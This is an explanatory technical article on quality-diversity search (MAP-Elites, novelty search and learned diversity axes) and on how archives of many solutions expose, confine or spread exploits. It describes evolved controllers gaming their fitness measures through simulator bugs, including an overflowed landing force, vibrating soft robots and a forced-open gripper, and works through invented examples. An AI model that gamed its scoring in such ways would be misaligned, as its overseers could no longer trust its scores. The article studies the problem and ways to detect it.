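# Quality-diversity archives and exploit solutions: how keeping many different solutions exposes, avoids or multiplies exploits

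## What a quality-diversity archive is and what counts as an exploit

Quality-diversity (QD) algorithms search for a large set of good solutions that differ from one another in ways the user chose beforehand. An ordinary optimizer returns only the best solution it has found. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, put the typical size of a QD result at a few thousand solutions. They say so many are useful because engineers rarely build the exact optimum that a program returns. Engineers mostly use optimization early in a design to look over the options, then pick one using knowledge missing from the cost function, such as which part is easy to manufacture.

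Quality-diversity methods come from evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a stock of candidate solutions, makes randomly altered copies of them (mutation) and favours the copies that score well. The score is called fitness, and it is assigned by an evaluator, which may be a physics simulator, a learned model, a set of test programs or a person. Fitness is usually the only information the search gets about what the designers want, so the search keeps and builds on any solution that scores well, even one that defeats the purpose of the score. A solution that scores well but defeats that purpose is an exploit. An honest solution earns its score by doing what the designers wanted.

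### Two exploits in simulated physics

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of odd results, many of which are exploits. In one account, from 1997, Robert Feldt was searching for software to control the gear that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers turned up almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which was suspicious. When the simulator calculated the force at the moment the hook catches, a number too large for the computer's memory rolled over to zero. A controller that produced an enormous force was therefore recorded as producing none, and it got a perfect score because the fitness function rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot.

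The second case comes from Nick Cheney and colleagues, who evolved soft-bodied robots made of small blocks. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer blocks. The search drifted towards bodies of only a few blocks. With steps that long, the lowest blocks could sink into the ground between steps before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed them back up, which gave the body free energy. The creatures vibrated and slid quickly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum body size and adjusted the time-step rule.

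A loophole can also exist without a bug. When Karl Sims evolved walking creatures in the 1990s, he measured fitness as average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and the search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. The simulator handled the physics of falling correctly, but the fitness measure counted a fall as travel.

### From novelty search to quality-diversity

QD did not start as a remedy for exploits. It started with deception, the problem of a fitness function that leads uphill into a dead end. Suppose a robot must cross a maze and its fitness is its closeness to the goal. A blind alley that stops just short of the goal scores well, and a search that follows the score stays in it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, dropped fitness from the search altogether. Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate for behaving unlike anything found before.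 The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the space of behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where the neighbours μ come from the current population and from a store of earlier novel finds. An objective for a two-legged robot might reward falling as far forward as possible, which probably never leads to walking. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling until the only new thing left is to stay up for a while. In both the maze task and the walking task it beat the same algorithm driven by fitness.

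Deception and exploits are easy to confuse. A deceptive trap keeps the search below the best available score, while an exploit may well have the best available score. The falling robot is in a trap if walking would eventually score more, but it has found an exploit if the trial is so short that a fall outscores a walk.

Rewarding novelty alone fails when the differences it rewards are unrelated to competence. A program can produce bodies of every height and weight, none of which move. In *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (2011), Lehman and Stanley therefore added a second reward, based on how many of a virtual creature's 15 nearest neighbours in height, mass and number of active joints it could out-travel. They compared similar bodies because a cheetah's body suits fast travel better than an ant's, so a single race among all bodies only eliminates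 the ants. Over 15 runs of each variant, novelty combined with one global race produced the fastest creatures. Novelty with local competition reached a lower top speed, but it covered more of the range of bodies and came closest to the best speed known for each kind. A typical run with local competition kept worm-like, one-legged and four-legged movers together, while the global race usually settled on one body plan.

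Pugh, Soros and colleagues named this family of methods in *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (2015). Mouret and Clune set out MAP-Elites, which became the standard algorithm, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015).

### The MAP-Elites loop

The user first chooses a fitness measure, such as a robot's speed, and a descriptor, which is a short list of measured features that describe the kind of solution, such as the robot's height, weight and energy use per metre. The user also chooses how finely to divide each feature. These divisions split the descriptor space into a grid of cells, which is the archive. Each cell holds at most one solution, called its elite, which is the best found so far with features in that cell's range. In the notation of Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, the aim is to find, for every descriptor b, the parameters θ with the highest fitness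 f(θ) among those whose descriptor b(θ) equals b.

The search then runs as follows.

```
archive = grid of empty cells
repeat for a fixed number of evaluations:
    if fewer than G candidates exist so far:
        x = a random solution
    else:
        parent = elite of a filled cell, all equally likely
        x = randomly mutated copy of parent
    fitness, descriptor = evaluate(x)
    c = the cell that the descriptor falls in
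    if c is empty, or fitness > fitness of the elite in c:
        x becomes the elite of c; any old elite is deleted
return archive
```

Some implementations also combine two parents, and the search can stop after a time limit or once a target share of cells is filled.

Several details of the loop matter when the evaluator has a loophole. Every elite is equally likely to become a parent, whatever its fitness, so a weak region of the grid gets as many attempts per filled cell as a strong one. The algorithm cannot target a particular cell, because a new candidate's descriptor is unknown until the evaluation is over. A candidate that lands far from its parent competes with whatever solution already occupies that cell. In a simulated task, the same simulator usually supplies both the fitness and the descriptor, so a fault in it can put a solution in the wrong cell as well as overrate it. Each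 contest is decided by one evaluation and never rerun, so a solution can win a cell through a lucky score when evaluation is noisy.

Grids become impractical as features are added, because the number of cells grows exponentially. With five divisions per feature, two features give 25 cells, six give 15,625 and ten give nearly ten million. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) replaces the grid with a fixed number of regions, however many features there are. The program scatters many random points through the descriptor space and groups them into k clusters, whose centres are well spread out. Each centre defines a region, called a Voronoi cell, made up of the points nearer to it than to any other centre. A new solution goes to the region with the nearest centre, and the loop is otherwise unchanged.

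### Coverage and QD-score

Two numbers commonly summarize an archive. Coverage is the fraction of cells that are filled. Some cells can never be filled, since physics may forbid a robot of a certain height and weight, and Mouret and Clune accordingly count only the cells that are possible to fill. The QD-score, which Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, use as their main measure, adds up the fitness of all the elites:

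QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

Here Qᵢ is the fitness of the elite in cell i, t is the number of cells, and an empty cell counts as zero. The sum rises when the search fills an empty cell or finds a better elite for a filled one.

Their maze experiments show why coverage is not enough. The archive for the simplest maze had 1,024 cells, one for each pattern of directions that a robot might mostly face during its run. Reaching the goal was worth 1,000 points, so a perfect archive would score 1,024,000. Most runs of plain MAP-Elites ended between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three ended at about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, although every cell was full. Many of the cells in those three runs held robots that drove around inside the maze's main trap.

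Coverage and QD-score both depend on the grid the user chose, an objection that Vassiliades and colleagues raise and that led Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) to propose measures that don't use a grid. Exploits cause a worse problem, because an exploit fills a cell just as a legitimate solution does and adds all of its unearned fitness to the QD-score. An archive full of exploits can therefore have excellent coverage and a higher QD-score than an archive of legitimate solutions to the same task. Pugh, Soros and Stanley found a way around the related problem of deception. During the search, fitness was the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring walls. They then scored the finished archives by the distance a robot would have to drive, which had not been available to any algorithm during the search. This second, more accurate measure is easy to compute in a maze. Feldt had no equivalent,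 because the only way to evaluate a landing was with the simulator, which was itself at fault.

### Exploits and valid surprises

A strange solution with a suspiciously high score may still be valid. Babak Hodjat tested a computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn to forward the right input signal. The search returned programs that seemed to have too few rules to solve it. The experimenters assumed an exploit and ran the programs on every possible case, expecting to expose a bug in the fitness calculation, but the programs passed every case. They used the order in which the logic engine evaluated their rules to do part of the computation. Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution that went beyond what the experimenters expected, along with a six-legged robot that walked with no foot touching the ground.

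Peter Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump. He first measured a jump by the highest point that the creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures were tall towers that stood still. He then changed the fitness measure to how high the block that started nearest the ground rose above the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times better, but on screen they were long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

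The multiplexer program and the toppling pole both had scores that looked too good, and fitness alone could not tell them apart. That took an exhaustive test in one case and a look at the behaviour in the other. The researchers compared the behaviour with their own purpose, which the score had only approximated. An optical design in the same collection shows the same gap between score and purpose, without any bug or trick of motion. It beat two earlier families of designs by a factor of two and met every formal specification of the problem, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had specified that the lenses should be of a size that someone could make.

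The same solution can therefore be an exploit for one person and legitimate for another. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, expecting clumsy pushing. The search found movements that struck the box at the right angle to force the fingers apart, leaving the box firmly held. Lehman and colleagues class this with exploits of bugs and faults because it undid the restriction the experimenters meant to study, but an operator who had to move a box with a broken gripper would welcome it. Feldt's experience with the aircraft controller led to work on using evolution to test software. A tester runs the search to find inputs that break the simulator, so the same controller, with the same fitness and the same place in any archive, would be a success.

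### Two opposite expectations

If the evaluator has a loophole, the MAP-Elites loop supports two opposite predictions. One is that the archive will supply alternatives to the exploit, because an exploit competes only in the cell where its descriptor puts it. If vibrating creatures all have tiny bodies, and body size is one of the axes, they can take only the cells for tiny bodies, and the best large walker survives even if it scores much lower. A search for a single optimum would have discarded that walker, but a user of the archive who notices the exploit can pick a solution from another cell.

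The other prediction is that the archive collects exploits. Each cell keeps only its highest-scoring solution, so wherever the search can reach a loophole, an exploit replaces the legitimate elite. Mutation can also spread an exploit from cell to cell. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in one of their experiments, most had a parent from a nearby part of the map, but whole lineages crossed long stretches of it. They consider this a strength because a good solution in one region can lead to good solutions in another, but exploits could spread the same way. Early uses of MAP-Elites are consistent with both predictions. Pugh, Soros and Stanley list a collection of walking gaits that a damaged robot can fall back on and a collection of images made to fool neural networks.

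## When an exploit fills one cell and when it fills every cell

Either prediction can come true, depending on the loophole. What decides it is a comparison of scores inside each cell. Since only the top scorer stays, a cell holds an exploit exactly when the best exploit found in it outscores the best honest solution found in it:

X(c) > H(c)

Here X(c) is the fitness of the best exploit that the search has found in cell c, and H(c) is the fitness of the best honest solution. If the search has found no honest solution in the cell, any exploit takes it. In a tie, whichever solution came first stays. (All this assumes that a second evaluation would give the same score. Noise complicates it, as a later section explains.)

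However many honest gaits the search has found in a cell, an exploit that scores even slightly higher than the best of them replaces it, and MAP-Elites deletes the honest gait. A user who later spots the exploit will not find the deleted gait in that cell. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) note in *Robots that can adapt like animals* that storing several solutions per cell could help, but they stored one to save computation. The replacement rule is still in use. *DéjàQ* (2026) applies it to training problems for a language model, and *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it deliberately to keep the strongest exploit in each cell.

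A cell keeps an honest solution if no exploit can have that cell's features, or if the exploits that can have them score lower than honest solutions. It also keeps one as long as the search hasn't found the exploit, but in a longer run the exploit may replace it.

### A two-legged robot with 25 cells

The following example is invented. A simulated two-legged robot has its speed in metres per second as its fitness. The descriptor is the share of time that each foot touches the ground, at five levels per foot, which gives 25 cells. Suppose the search finds an honest gait for every cell, even the one where neither foot touches the ground, with these speeds:

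| Right foot | Left foot 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose the simulator has a fault, bug A, that lets the robot slide at 0.9 as long as both feet are down at least 75% of the time. Only the four cells at the bottom right of the table include gaits that meet this condition. The honest gaits there reach 0.3 at most, so the slide replaces them in all four cells. The other 21 cells keep their honest elites, including the best walker at 0.5.

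Bug B adds 10 to the recorded speed of any gait that triggers it, and the robot can trigger it whatever its feet are doing. The slowest exploit scores 10.1 and the fastest legitimate gait scores 0.5, so exploits fill all 25 cells.

A search for a single optimum returns an exploit in both cases, the slide under bug A and a gait with a recorded speed of 10.5 under bug B. The archive contains an alternative only under bug A, and it helps only a user who realizes something is wrong with the slide. A user who takes the archive's top-scoring entry gets the slide too.

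Bug B is so destructive because the trick combines with every kind of gait. Even a bonus of 0.01 would let it take every cell, because the search can add the trick to the best honest gait in each cell and beat that gait by 0.01. The bug is also easy to miss on a heat map of the archive. If the colours run from the lowest score to the highest, the map looks the same with or without the bug, since every cell has gained the same amount.

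A weak exploit can fill cells in an archive without changing the result of a single-optimum search. Suppose a third fault records a speed of 0.25 for a robot that only trembles, at any level of foot contact. The trembling robot takes the 12 cells where honest gaits reach only 0.1 or 0.2. A search for the fastest gait would still return the honest walker at 0.5, and its user might never learn about the fault. The archive is therefore more useful for testing the simulator, but less useful for finding a gait from one of those 12 cells.

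Real loopholes come in both forms. The vibrating soft robots, which needed tiny bodies, resemble bug A. Another case that Lehman and colleagues report looks more like bug B. Karl Sims was evolving swimmers in a simulator that accumulated errors when body parts moved fast. Some creatures gained energy from these errors by quickly twitching small body parts, and swam at unrealistic speeds. Bodies of almost any shape can probably twitch this way, so an archive sorted by body shape would offer little protection.

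### Confining bug B with a third axis

Suppose bug B works by driving a foot into the ground so hard that the simulator throws the robot forward. The designers can then add a third axis with two levels, normal and abnormal contact force, which doubles the grid to 50 cells. Every gait that triggers the bug now lands in the abnormal half and takes the 25 cells there. The honest gaits keep the 25 cells in the normal half, although neither the simulator nor the scores have changed. (The next section takes up how designers choose axes.)

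Measuring contact force is realistic. Cully and colleagues tried the force on each leg as one of several alternatives to their usual descriptor, though they were checking whether their results depended on the choice of descriptor, not looking for exploits.

The extra axis fails if the simulator gets the force wrong. Feldt's aircraft controller produced an enormous force that the simulator recorded as zero, so an archive with a force axis would have stored it among the gentlest landings. The axis also fails if the line between normal and abnormal force is set too high. If a force just under the line still earns a bonus of 0.1, the search can add that force to the legitimate gaits in the normal half, and the higher-scoring versions will replace the originals there too.

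Designers who have not seen the exploit have little reason to divide the archive by contact force. Once they have seen it, they may prefer to repair the simulator, as Cheney and colleagues did. The axis is most useful when designers distrust a part of the simulator that they can't easily fix, but can measure how heavily a solution relies on it.

### Exploits as parents

An exploit also affects the rest of the search because it can become a parent. Every elite is equally likely to be chosen, so the share of parents that are exploits equals the share of filled cells that hold exploits. The table gives that share for full archives, along with the QD-score (the total fitness of all elites).

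| Simulator and archive | Cells holding exploits | Highest score | QD-score | Exploits among parents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bug | 0 of 25 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0% |
| Bug A | 4 of 25 | 0.9 | 9.3 | 16% |
| Bug B | 25 of 25 | 10.5 | 256.5 | 100% |
| Bug B, with force axis | 25 of 50 | 10.5 | 263.0 | 50% |

Mouret and Clune note that most evolutionary algorithms favour high scorers when choosing parents. If the chance of becoming a parent were proportional to fitness, the four exploits of bug A would supply 39% of parents, compared with 16% when every solution in the archive has an equal chance. With the force axis in place, the exploits of bug B would supply 98% instead of 50%, and the honest half of the archive would get almost no attempts at improvement.

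Under bug A, a mutated slider that lands outside the four flat-footed cells has too little foot contact to trigger the bug, so it competes there on its real speed. The bug wastes at most the 16% of attempts that start from sliders, and some of those may still lead to good gaits.

Bug B spreads, since a mutated copy can keep the bug and land anywhere. Suppose honest gaits fill all 25 cells when the search first finds the bug, in a single cell. Suppose also that one copy in ten keeps the bug, that copies land in every cell with equal chance, and that the search never finds the bug independently again. When k cells hold exploits, the chance that the next candidate converts another cell is

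0.1 × (k/25) × ((25 − k)/25)

The average wait for each conversion is one divided by that chance. The waits from k = 1 to k = 24 add up to about 1,900 evaluations before the last elite without the exploit disappears. Real mutants tend to land near their parents, which slows the spread, but real runs are long; Cully and colleagues ran 40 million evaluations to build one archive.

Walking without the bug then stops improving. A mutant that loses the bug and walks at 0.6 cannot displace an elite that scores 10.1, even though 0.6 is a new record for bug-free walking. When the scores are sound, the same exchange between cells helps. Mouret and Clune point to evidence that searching all the cells together finds better solutions for each cell than searching each cell separately.

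### A hexapod that walked on its elbows

The cell for zero foot contact in the invented grid has a real counterpart. Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to build a stock of gaits that would let a six-legged robot keep walking after damage. A controller had 36 settings, each with 21 possible values. The descriptor was the share of time each foot touched the ground in simulation, checked every 30 milliseconds. Each share was recorded at one of five levels from 0 to 100%, so the six feet gave 15,625 cells. Fitness was the distance covered in a set direction in five seconds. Each finished archive held about 13,000 gaits.

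One cell called for the fastest gait in which no foot touches the ground. The researchers recall in the press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" that they assumed evolution could not fill it. When they found that the cell was filled, they watched the video and saw the robot flip onto its back and crawl on its elbows with its feet in the air.

The gait met the zero-contact condition because any contact the feet made before the robot flipped onto its back did not count. According to Lehman and colleagues, the evaluation ignored the first few tenths of a second in order to judge the settled, repeating gait and not the robot's starting position. This choice was reasonable, since ordinary gaits also take a moment to settle.

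The elbow walker had little or no competition for its cell, because no gait that uses the feet can enter it. Even a very slow crawl could hold the cell, whereas a search for the fastest gait overall would have kept the crawl only if it outran every other gait. Feldt became suspicious because a score was too good, but here the researchers noticed a full cell that should have been empty, which a list of scores would not have shown.

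Lehman and colleagues count elbow walking as a valid solution, which seems right for the researchers' purpose. The researchers wanted many different ways of moving. Elbow walking did move the robot, and because it needs no feet, it could be useful when the feet are damaged. Someone who wanted the robot to carry a package on its back would call the same gait an exploit.

The physical robot's depth camera, which Cully and colleagues used to measure how far it had walked, sat on top of its body, so a robot crawling on its back would be lying on the camera. When damage made the robot flip over, the camera gave false distance readings of several metres, forwards or backwards. The researchers set all readings below zero or above two metres to zero. Without that cut-off, a robot on its back could have had the best score without moving, because the gaits that the undamaged robot settled on typically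 covered about 1.6 metres in the five seconds, and few covered more than 1.8.

### A gripper forced open

The robot arm of Ecarlat and colleagues is a harder case. When the gripper worked, MAP-Elites found ways to push a small box across the table, grasp it and even launch it into a basket. Lehman and colleagues describe how the arm still grasped the box after the researchers disabled the gripper. The arm starts with its gripper closed and pushes the box towards its own base. It then draws the gripper in closer to the base and sweeps it fast across the table, which forces the fingers open around the box so that the arm can lift and hold it.

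Elbow walking fills one cell because zero contact by all six feet is one particular combination of features. The forced grasp can supply elites for many cells in an archive of final box positions, because once the gripper holds the box, the arm can move it to a broad range of places. Bug B also fills many cells, but many of those the forced grasp fills might otherwise have stayed empty. When a push and a forced grasp lead to the same cell, the archive keeps only the higher scorer, so a researcher who wanted the best push to that position may not find it there.

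The forced grasp remains an exploit for the experimenters, but it is a valid discovery for an operator whose gripper has jammed, provided the blow does not damage the fingers. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes the grasp in its public list of cases where a system satisfies its stated objective but misses the intended outcome.

Whether a workaround counts as an exploit depends on what the experimenters intended. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to make a simulated robot arm reach a point in the air, and evolution was taking five times as long as before. Lehman and colleagues recount that a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The evolved networks compensated by repeatedly turning the elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the entire robot towards the target until the arm reached it. The forced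 grasp also made up for a disabled part, but here the motor had been disabled by accident, and the researchers wanted the arm to reach the target, which it did. The movement is therefore a legitimate solution, and watching it also revealed the bug.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) make a similar point about learning systems in general. An exploited loophole can be a good sign to someone developing an algorithm, because the algorithm has found a new way to reach the stated objective, but it is a problem for someone who needs the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and see no objective way to tell the two apart. That is true of the behaviour alone, but the elbow walker and the forced grasp are both fairly easy to judge once it is clear who wants the robot and for what.

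MAP-Elites has no access to that information, so it ranks a push and a forced grasp by the same score whoever the archive is for. Adding a descriptor axis for how far the fingers had opened could still serve both users of the arm, because pushes with closed fingers and forced grasps would fall into different cells. The experimenters could then study the pushes while the operator used the grasps, and they wouldn't have to agree on which solutions were exploits.

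## Choosing the axes of diversity by hand or from human similarity judgments

An exploit shows up in an archive as a distinct solution only if at least one axis separates it from the intended ones. The hexapod that walked on its elbows stood out because the researchers had chosen foot contact as the descriptor. If they had chosen the robot's final position, another common descriptor for hexapods, an elbow crawl would have competed for a cell with every ordinary walk that ended in the same place. The archive would have kept it only if it scored higher, and its cell would not have shown that the robot was upside down.

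Designers can choose the axes of diversity by hand or have a program learn them, either from unlabelled data or from people's judgments of which solutions are alike.

### Hand-written axes

A hand-written axis, such as contact force in the 25-cell example, has a known meaning, but somebody has to think of the distinction beforehand. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) describes a simulated arm that pushes an air-hockey puck. If the descriptor is the puck's final position, the search favours shots that end in different places, but not different routes to the same place. Suppose a simulator fault let a fast puck pass through a wall. That shot would compete with a valid one that bounced to the same spot, and the archive might keep only the one that went through the wall.

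Sometimes nobody can define an axis of diversity by hand. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) cites games such as StarCraft and Dota, where even experts struggle to define a measure of playing style. But people can often tell which two of three players behave alike.

### Axes learned from sensor data

Grillotti and Cully's alternative, AURORA, learns its axes from sensor data. Each evaluation returns the fitness and some raw data, such as a 64-by-64-pixel camera image (12,288 numbers). A neural network called an autoencoder compresses the data to a few numbers, ten by default, and is trained to reconstruct the original from them. Those numbers become the descriptor. AURORA retrains the network on the stored solutions after iterations 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, and recalculates every descriptor each time.

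Learned coordinates have no fixed range, so AURORA does without a grid. It admits a solution if its descriptor lies farther than a threshold d from the nearest stored one, and it keeps adjusting d to hold the number of stored solutions N near a target:

d ← d × (1 + K × (N − N_target))

where K is a constant that sets the strength of the correction.

Grillotti and Cully compared AURORA with a similar algorithm that used the final position as a hand-written descriptor, in three simulated tasks with 20 runs each. AURORA reached nearly as many final positions, although its descriptor was not designed to capture position. In the hexapod task, they also counted the combinations of forward tilt and sideways roll in which the robot ended up. AURORA covered more of these than the hand-written version whenever its descriptor had more than two numbers, and some runs found ways to roll the robot onto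 its back. Learned axes can therefore distinguish a trick that the designers did not foresee from other solutions.

The trick has to change the data noticeably, though. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately, so it tends to use its few available numbers to encode whatever changes the picture most. The hexapod's camera took a single picture at the end of a three-second run, so a gait that gained speed from an unrealistic contact force but finished in a normal pose would produce an ordinary picture.

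Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, also found that AURORA performed only very slightly worse than MAP-Elites on hand-written axes. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, replaced the sensor data with a controller's occupancy measure, which records how often the controller visits each state and takes each action there. An exploit that depends on unusual states should be visible in this measure, but the method then compresses the measure to a few dimensions, which could hide the exploit.

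### From similarity judgments to axes

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* that unsupervised axes capture the overall variation among current solutions, which may not be the variation that leads to new and better ones. Their method, QDHF, trains the axes on people's judgments of which of two solutions, x₂ or x₃, is more like a third, x₁.

A feature extractor turns each solution into a list of numbers y, and a projection turns y into a much shorter list z by taking weighted sums. Each number in z is one axis of the archive. The judgments train only the weights of the projection. If the person picks x₂, training tries to reduce the triplet loss:

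L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

D is the distance between two solutions in the space of the axes, and m is a margin fixed in advance. The loss is zero once x₃ is at least m farther from x₁ than x₂ is. Until then, training changes the weights to pull x₂ closer to x₁ and push x₃ away.

In this invented triplet, a two-legged robot has an upright walk A, a crouched walk B and an upright slide C that exploits a simulator bug. Each gait has two features, torso height and foot lift, both scaled from 0 to 1. The archive's single axis at first measures only torso height (weights 1 and 0). The margin is 0.5. The judge watches the three gaits and says that B is more like A than C is.

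| Gait | Torso height | Foot lift | Position on the axis at the start | After one step | After two steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, upright walk | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| B, crouched walk | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| C, upright slide | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Triplet loss | | | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0 |

At the start, A is 0.6 from B and only 0.1 from C, so the loss is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.0. The loss rises by 0.5 for each unit of weight on torso height and falls by 0.6 for each unit on foot lift. A gradient descent step of size 1 changes the weights to 0.5 for torso height and 0.6 for foot lift, and a second step changes them to 0 and 1.2. A is then 0.12 from B and 0.84 from C, which satisfies the margin. The judge never mentioned foot lift or needed to know about the bug, but the axis now measures foot lift and places the slide far from both walks.

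A judge who paid more attention to posture might have grouped the slide with the upright walk. The starting loss would then be 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 0, and training would change nothing. If the designers divided the axis from 0 to 1 into five equal cells, the slide and the upright walk would compete for the top cell.

Judgments collected only at the start of a run would compare random solutions, which are mostly poor. QDHF therefore updates the projection four times, at the first iteration and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the run, using a quarter of its judgments each time. After each update, it restarts the search from the current solutions with the new axes.

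### Learned axes against hand-written ones

Ding and colleagues first tested QDHF on two tasks with known hand-written axes. In one, a ten-jointed arm had to reach as many points as possible while keeping its joint angles similar. In the other, a robot moved through a maze. A program, rather than people, made the similarity judgments by comparing the true end positions of the arm or the robot, with 1,000 judgments for the arm and 200 for the maze. MAP-Elites then ran on the learned axes, in 20 trials for the arm and 10 for the maze.

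To compare the methods fairly, the researchers sorted the solutions into a separate archive with the hand-written axes and calculated its QD-score on a scale from 0 to 100. They did this once with all the solutions found during the run and once with only those left in the final archive.

| Source of the axes | Arm, all solutions | Arm, final archive | Maze, all solutions | Maze, final archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
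| Hand-written | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Judgments collected only at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Best AURORA variant | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |

QDHF nearly matches the hand-written axes when every solution found during the search is counted. In the final archive, which is what a user would receive, it falls well short of them in both tasks. In the maze, its QD-score is no better than AURORA's, although it covers slightly more cells. The search found the missing solutions, but the archive replaced them with others that the learned axes treated as similar. An archive can lose a legitimate solution in the same way when its axes place an exploit close to it.

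Wang and colleagues developed their method, DivHF, at about the same time. Their judge names both the most similar pair and the most different pair among three solutions. Suppose the pairs are (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, x₃). The model then estimates the probability that a judge would call the first pair more similar:

P = exp(λ·s₁₂) / (exp(λ·s₁₂) + exp(λ·s₁₃))

where s₁₂ and s₁₃ are the similarities of the two pairs on the learned axes and λ controls how sharply the model distinguishes them. The loss is −log P. With λ = 1 and similarities of 0.9 and 0.4, for instance, P is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Unlike the triplet loss, this one never reaches exactly zero, so even a triple that the model already orders correctly keeps exerting some pull on the axes.

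They tried it on four simulated walking robots with 25,000 triples. A program again gave the answers, this time by comparing the share of time each foot touched the ground. A neural network read the full movement and produced the descriptor. The table shows the percentage of test triples for which the learned axes picked both pairs correctly, and the QD-score in thousands after sorting the solutions by foot contact.

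| Robot | Correct, DivHF | Correct, autoencoder | QD-score, hand-written | DivHF | QDHF's loss | Autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 56% | 17% | 2,550 | 853 | 784 | 749 |
| Walker2D | 66% | 25% | 700 | 354 | 372 | 210 |
| Ant | 72% | 37% | 797 | 279 | 266 | 26 |
| Humanoid | 31% | 25% | 725 | 350 | 212 | 289 |

The autoencoder ordered the HalfCheetah triples little better than guessing, which would get one in six right, so its axes had almost nothing to do with foot contact. DivHF did better on every robot, but the hand-written axes scored about 2.5 times as high on average. Better agreement with the judge didn't guarantee a better archive. A simpler variant of DivHF ordered only 35% of the HalfCheetah triples correctly but reached a QD-score of 1.368 million.

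The robot experiments in both papers test how well a method recovers a distinction the researchers had already written down. This is a fair way to evaluate the training, but a designer who could write down the distinction would do better to use it directly. DivHF would also take a lot of time with real judges. One person would need about 70 hours to judge 25,000 triples at ten seconds each, and Wang and colleagues found that using too few triples made the axes worse.

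### Images with no hand-written axes

Ding and colleagues also applied QDHF to pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, for which they had no hand-written axes. They measured fitness with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The comparison method generated 2,000 random pictures, as many as QDHF did, and kept the 400 with the highest CLIP scores.

One group of prompts described two objects with different properties, such as a brown car and a red clock. In the comparison method's pictures for that prompt, the clock's red spread to the car, but the CLIP scores were still high. Average CLIP scores on these prompts were almost the same for the two methods (71.8 for QDHF and 71.6 for the comparison). However, when people saw nine pictures from each method, they judged QDHF's set more accurate 52.8% of the time and the other set 40.6% of the time. An archive can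 help in this way when the score has a weakness. CLIP scores did not reliably separate the right pictures from the wrong ones, but the more varied set contained more right ones for a person to find.

The 10,000 similarity judgments behind these axes came from DreamSim, a model trained on human judgments of 20,000 picture triplets. DreamSim also measured how varied the results were, so its higher figure for QDHF (an average distance of 0.52 against 0.41) is weak evidence. The human ratings are better evidence, and for prompts with a single subject, people found QDHF's pictures more diverse 66.7% of the time and the comparison pictures more diverse 24.8% of the time. For a prompt about an urban downtown, QDHF produced day and night scenes that otherwise looked much alike. Ding and colleagues think DreamSim probably generalizes poorly to cityscapes, and axes based on its judgments will miss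 the differences it misses.

### Exploits that look honest

Judges can only compare what they see. Suppose bug B from the 25-cell example, which inflates the recorded speed, leaves the movement looking normal. A person watching videos will group the exploit with legitimate gaits that look the same, and training on those judgments will put them in the same cell. Similarity judgments therefore work best against exploits that look strange, like the slide in the example.

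Judges' answers can't produce an axis for something the features leave out, so showing judges more, such as a graph of contact forces beside the video, would help only if the feature extractor also measures force. In QDHF's arm task, the features came entirely from the joint angles, and in the maze they were the robot's positions over time.

Asking more people won't fix this either. To imitate careless judges, Ding and colleagues reversed a random share of the answers in the arm task. The final archive's QD-score fell only from 56.4 to 55.6 with 5% of answers reversed, but it fell to 35.4 with 20%. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many triplets, but an exploit that looks like a legitimate solution misleads most judges in the same direction.

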